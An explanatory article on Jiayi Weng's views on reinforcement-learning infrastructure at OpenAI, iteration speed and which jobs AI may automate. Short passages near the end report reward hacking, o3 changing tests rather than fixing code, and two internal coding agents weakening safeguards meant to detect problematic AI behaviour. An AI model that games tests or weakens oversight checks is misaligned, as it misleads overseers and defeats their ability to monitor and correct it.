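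But a change to the algorithm, a different formula for turning scores into updates, also raised the ceiling by a large margin. So did larger batches of prompts, longer answers and a larger model. How the software averaged the scores or overlapped sampling with training mostly affected how fast the model improved.

These results depend on what else is in the system. When Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices and then undid them one at a time, most versions reached about the same ceiling and differed mainly in speed. Even removing the 32-bit fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that algorithms perform similarly once the arithmetic is sound, but it also means a good algorithm can make a numerical fault less harmful.

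The fix still helped a larger mixture-of-experts model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout. Because much of the work took place at Meta, this is the closest thing to evidence for Weng's guess about Llama. It shows that RL on a Llama model can have such a fault, though Meta's training of its released models may not have had it.

The curves also show a problem with counting tests. Suppose two hypothetical methods both start at 0.20, with B = 1. One has a ceiling of 0.52 and makes half its gain in 1,000 GPU-hours, while the other has a ceiling of 0.61 and needs 2,000 GPU-hours to make half its gain.

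| GPU-hours | Ceiling 0.52 | Ceiling 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| 4,000 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| 16,000 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

A team that stopped after 1,000 GPU-hours would choose the worse method, even if its software had no bugs. Khatri and colleagues saw the ranking of real methods reverse in this way with more compute. Their first comparisons took 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours each. At 3,500 GPU-hours per test, 300 tests a week would keep 6,250 GPUs busy day and night. Good infrastructure helps a team use that many GPUs, but someone has to pay for them first.

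### Data and a score worth trusting

Josh McGrath, who has worked on post-training for several OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o3, has a different emphasis. According to the show notes to Latent Space's *[State of Post-Training] From GPT-4.1 to 5.1*, recorded at NeurIPS 2025, he thinks the real innovation lies in data quality, trust in the signal (the score) and getting results with fewer tokens. He sees RLHF and RL with verifiable rewards as the same kind of mathematics with different inputs, but he trusts a checked answer more than a human preference.

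McGrath agrees with Weng about a good deal. Neither thinks clever optimization methods matter most. McGrath says RL has "way more moving parts than pre-training", including tasks, grading systems and outside partners, and describes monitoring training runs at half past midnight and having to jump into unfamiliar code. He also says universities produce too few people who can do both distributed systems and machine-learning research, which is close to Weng's complaint that students can't learn this work at school.

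When the host asked whether bug-free infrastructure could make up for everything else, including the algorithm and the environment, Weng said yes. But bug-free software does not prevent reward hacking. If the score favours long answers, fixing a bug in the update may only make the model's answers grow longer sooner. Weng could reply that a faulty grading program is also a bug, which is often fair for mathematics or code. That reply is harder to make about a reward model that has accurately learned people's preference for long answers, because there is no line of code to correct. The team needs different data or a different idea of what to reward.

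McGrath also expects the bottleneck to keep moving, every few weeks by his account, whereas Weng expects it to stay in the infrastructure.

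## Rebuilding the system, and whether AI can take over the work

### How infrastructure decays

Weng expects infrastructure to remain the bottleneck, partly because it gets worse as a company grows. He blames the loss of context, meaning the knowledge someone needs to change a project correctly. One engineer writes some code, and another takes it over without knowing everything the first one knew. When many people do this, Weng told WhynotTV Podcast, everyone ends up writing strange things.

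He gave no example, so this one is hypothetical. Suppose an engineer uses a score of 0 to mean that the reward model returned no result, and writes code that discards such answers. A colleague later adds maths problems, where 0 means a wrong answer. Each piece of code makes sense on its own, but together they discard every wrong answer. If the model gets 60 problems out of 100 right, the software reports a perfect score. Training also stops working. Every remaining answer scores 1, so subtracting the average leaves 0 for each, and the model has nothing to learn from. The code doesn't crash, so a researcher may conclude that the idea being tested was useless.

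Weng was roughly OpenAI's 280th employee, and the host said the company had more than 3,000 in 2025. That is about 11 times as many people, but about 115 times as many pairs of people who might need to keep each other informed. Most of those pairs never need to talk, but Weng thinks a large organisation finds it harder to keep context consistent than to keep its staff talented. He compares running a company to maintaining a code library, since both depend on consistency. Decisions have to reach the bottom of the company intact, and news of progress has to reach the top. Otherwise, some parts of the company move while others stay put. He says the code becomes inconsistent first, then both the code and the organisation become bloated, and every iteration takes longer.

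### The rebuild and the DeepSeek warning

When Weng gave the interview, his team was rebuilding OpenAI's infrastructure. The existing version was more than three years old and had a lot of technical debt, old shortcuts that make later changes harder. He was probably replacing code he had worked on from the start, since three years earlier he was connecting PPO to a new codebase. The team planned to settle the overall design first, and the new code would apparently stay small, judging from the transcript. Researchers would state what they needed and perhaps change a setting, without working on distributed training themselves.

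DeepSeek was one reason for the rebuild. Weng said competition from other companies did not affect his daily work much, but DeepSeek had said on Twitter that it iterated very fast, and OpenAI was slower. (The English text again mishears *diédài*, "iteration", as "deadline".) *Insights from the Jiayi Weng Interview* also says that DeepSeek's speed alarmed OpenAI but its leaderboard scores did not. OpenAI had long since stopped doing anything special for LMSYS, a public ranking based on users' votes. Weng relied on DeepSeek's public statements and gave no figures for either company.

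When asked whether OpenAI was the best in the world at iterating, Weng said "No, definitely not." He thought a team that left to found a start-up would iterate much faster, because it would have less code, fewer people to consult and only one use to serve, while OpenAI has to balance many. He expects every company to slow down this way as it grows, so the important difference between them is how much they slow down.

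This makes it harder to believe that iteration speed decides everything, because if it did, small start-ups should be beating OpenAI. The host suggested that start-ups lack other things, such as feedback from users, and Weng called it a trade-off. Start-ups also have far fewer processors to run experiments on. A rebuild doesn't remove the cause of the decay, since new people will soon add new uses to the new code. Weng seems to accept this, because he says every generation of infrastructure is eventually replaced.

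OpenAI had already rebuilt something similar for GPT-5. TBPN Digest's *Max Schwarzer on GPT-5's post-training breakthrough* (2025) summarises an interview with Schwarzer, who led much of the research for that model. An early version fell short of OpenAI's internal standard, so the team spent several months dismantling and rebuilding the post-training stack. Schwarzer estimated that this improved the model as much as ten times the pre-training compute would have.

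It was probably a different rebuild, because Weng's team was still working on its own after GPT-5 came out. A "stack" can also include data and scoring, and Schwarzer gave much of the credit to a better reward function that penalised false statements. He said the same approach made GPT-5 much less likely than the earlier o3 to change a program's tests instead of fixing the program. His account supports Josh McGrath's emphasis on scores a team can trust at least as much as it supports Weng's emphasis on software.

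### Researchers first, then engineers

The host said that researchers who only change settings sounded like the first people at OpenAI AI would replace, and Weng agreed. He expects AI to replace infrastructure engineers next and salespeople later, because they have to persuade another person to pay.

Weng's argument again rests on how much context the work requires. A newcomer can run a routine experiment with little knowledge of the system by writing a loop, setting up the data and waiting for the result. AI can also suggest ideas to test. Changing the infrastructure without breaking it takes much more knowledge.

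Weng gave two reasons why AI could not yet do his job. Training data contains almost no code like his, because the few companies that write it keep it private. Feedback is also slow and expensive. Suppose each test of a change takes ten hours on 1,000 GPUs that rent for $2 an hour each. Each attempt would cost $20,000, so an agent that needed 50 attempts would spend $1 million and about three weeks. Some faults, like the one in the VeXact experiment, take even longer to appear.

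The third reason Bojie Li reports is that an AI system inside a company has far less context than an employee does. This obstacle could shrink quickly. Weng says anyone with his context could do his job. If so, a capable AI with the same documents, conversations and history might be able to do it too.

He had already seen colleagues expect this too soon. Before OpenAI released o1, the first of the o-series, staff used it internally under the code name Strawberry. People thought it would replace Weng, or that they could write terrible code and let the model clean it up. A year or two later, the bad code was still there. Weng concluded that people overreact to new models and that change comes slowly.

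John Schulman, Weng's former team leader, has noticed the same pattern. He discussed it with Dwarkesh Patel and two other researchers in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (September 2026). Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. According to 张, in *我们距离RSI还有多远*, Schulman said each new model amazes people and then starts to seem dull, because models still lack judgement in research and engineering. He thought this cycle might repeat more often than people expect. But he also predicted that AI could surpass the best human experts at all work done on a computer within three or four years, so he doesn't share Weng's view that change will be slow.

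Weng's most ambitious idea is an AI with unlimited context that coordinates a whole company. He argues that large organisations lose information as it passes between people, because each person can hold only so much in mind. An AI with every team's work in its context could prevent this, and he suggests that it might become the chief executive. Earlier in the interview, however, he calls Sam Altman perhaps the hardest person for AI to replace, because Altman deals with investors and governments, and because employees identify with him. The two remarks are consistent only if the AI handles coordination and a person handles persuasion. The need for persuasion is also why he puts sales last among the jobs AI could take over.

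### Improving a program without training a network

Weng's essay *Learning Beyond Gradients* describes a coding agent that maintained and improved a program over many rounds. He was maintaining EnvPool in his spare time and wanted a lightweight way to check that its games behaved correctly. He asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.4, to write rule-based players with no neural network.

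The first attempt at Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball into a wall of bricks, was mediocre. Weng then asked for a whole system of experiments instead of a single program. Codex wrote the rules, ran full games, logged every trial, watched replays of its failures, changed the code and checked that earlier abilities still worked. Weng calls this *heuristic learning*. The training of Codex's own network had finished beforehand, and only the program changed. It began with a score of 99 and improved in four steps:

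| Score | What Codex changed | What still went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 387 | removed an offset from the paddle's aim | the ball settled into a loop that hit no new bricks |
| 507 | shifted the aim now and then after a long spell without points | the paddle ran too far ahead of fast, low balls |
| 839 | aimed only three steps ahead of those balls | late in the game, the shifts pulled the paddle out of position |
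| 864 | reduced the shift as the ball came close, and allowed for the paddle's delay | nothing, since 864 is the maximum |

The program that scored 387 was already good at returning the ball. Weng thinks a person might have kept improving its accuracy, but Codex found the loop by studying a replay and the last few dozen moves.

He then ran the same process without supervision on 57 Atari games. Codex played each one from screen images and from the game's memory, three times each, for a total of 342 runs. He compared them with two versions of PPO, using a scale on which random play scores 0 and a human score is 1. The figures are medians across the games:

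| Method | Around 1 million steps | Around 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, from images | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Codex, from memory | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| PPO, two versions | clearly lower | 0.88 and 0.92 |

The results were uneven. Codex did relatively well at Bowling and Tennis, but PPO was much stronger at Atlantis and Video Pinball. The comparison counts only steps in the game, not the computing Codex needed to read logs, watch videos and write code, so it doesn't show that the method uses less computing overall.

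In Montezuma's Revenge, which requires a long sequence of correct moves, one run reached 400 points by replaying a fixed list of 86 actions. A program that plays this way cannot recover if anything changes. Weng also can't imagine an agent solving ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs, with plain Python code and no neural network.

The essay is personal, but it also applies to old infrastructure. He argues that how hard a program is to maintain depends less on its number of lines than on how many connected parts a change has to take into account. Separate modules, good tests and written records reduce the load on the agent. If a program keeps accumulating fixes and nobody simplifies it, it eventually becomes too tangled for the agent as well. He described the same decay happening at OpenAI, but here the history is in files that the next agent can read.

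The experiments had a great advantage over his job because feedback was easier to get. Each Atari run was limited to 20 million frames. At its best measured speed, EnvPool can run the game for that many frames in about 19 seconds, though choosing the moves takes longer. A game also gives an exact score, whereas a training system can produce a plausible number that is wrong.

### What OpenAI's agents could do by late 2026

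OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, gives a first test of his forecast. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these estimates of how often agents finished work without human help:

| Work given to agents | Success | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Research tasks that take a person 2–4 hours | 46%, up from 23% in March | October |
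| Research tasks that take a person 4–8 hours | 35%, up from 13% in March | October |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% | 1 August to 18 October |
| Writing inference and serving code | 25% | 1 August to 18 October |

Inference and serving code, which runs a finished model to produce answers, is the closest of these categories to Weng's work because RL systems need similar software for sampling. The low success rate of 25% fits his view that infrastructure is hard to automate. But RL infrastructure also has to calculate updates and keep two copies of a model in agreement, so its success rate could be higher or lower.

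Monitoring is also part of running an RL system, and agents did it well. But an agent can notice that a reward has collapsed without knowing how to fix the cause. The two figures suggest that AI may take over different parts of an infrastructure engineer's job at very different times, a possibility that Weng's simple order of professions leaves out.

The figures of 46% for research tasks and 25% for serving code are also a risky basis for concluding that AI will replace researchers first. The categories cover different periods and may contain tasks of different lengths. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so even the rise from 23% to 46% may partly reflect better choices.

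Letting an agent try again only partly makes up for a 25% success rate. Four independent attempts would have a 68% chance of at least one success, but someone would then have to work out which attempt was correct, and for Weng's kind of code that is the slow and expensive part. Attempts by the same model are also likely to fail for the same reason, so the chance of a success is probably lower than 68%.

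Agents do better where a fault produces a clear signal. In November 2026 OpenAI described its Performance Factory, in which Codex agents investigate alerts about ChatGPT slowing down, find the cause and work on a repair. A change in speed is easy to measure, although the engineers who built the system call fixing the slowdown the hard part. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) describes an example closer to Weng's job, in which Anthropic's model Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. Agents can therefore do this kind of work, but we can't tell from one example how often they succeed.

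Weng had said he would worry about letting AI change his infrastructure code directly. He had some reason to, because an agent that can edit the software can edit the checks on its own work. EconoTimes also reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to detect problematic AI behaviour.

### Whether ideas will stay cheap

Jiayi Weng's forecast that AI will replace researchers first depends on his view that ideas are easy to come up with and correct tests are scarce. Lilian Weng, who also works at OpenAI, disagrees. *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* (Constantin, 2026) reports that she returned to the company in July 2026 to work on recursive self-improvement. According to news reports in December, she said that good ideas are now what is scarce.

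In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) predicts that AI models will be superhuman at engineering software for large groups of GPUs within a few years. He thinks experiments will then be much easier to run, and good ideas could be worth much more than good execution. This reverses the order in Jiayi Weng's forecast, since AI would master the engineering first and researchers with good judgement would become more valuable.

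The two views may describe different years. Jiayi Weng was speaking in 2025, when engineering limited how many ideas a team could test. Suppose AI engineers let every laboratory run 300 correct tests a week, and one test in 1,000 turns up an important idea. Each laboratory would have a 26% chance of finding one each week. A laboratory whose judgement triples the chance of success per test would have a 59% chance, and its rivals could no longer make up the difference with better infrastructure.

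That advantage lasts only while people have better ideas than AI does. The OpenAI staff interviewed for the November report still complained about agents' research judgement, and they said the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development came from humans. But they said Codex had helped produce key insights about pre-training for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of continuing to have better ideas than AI.
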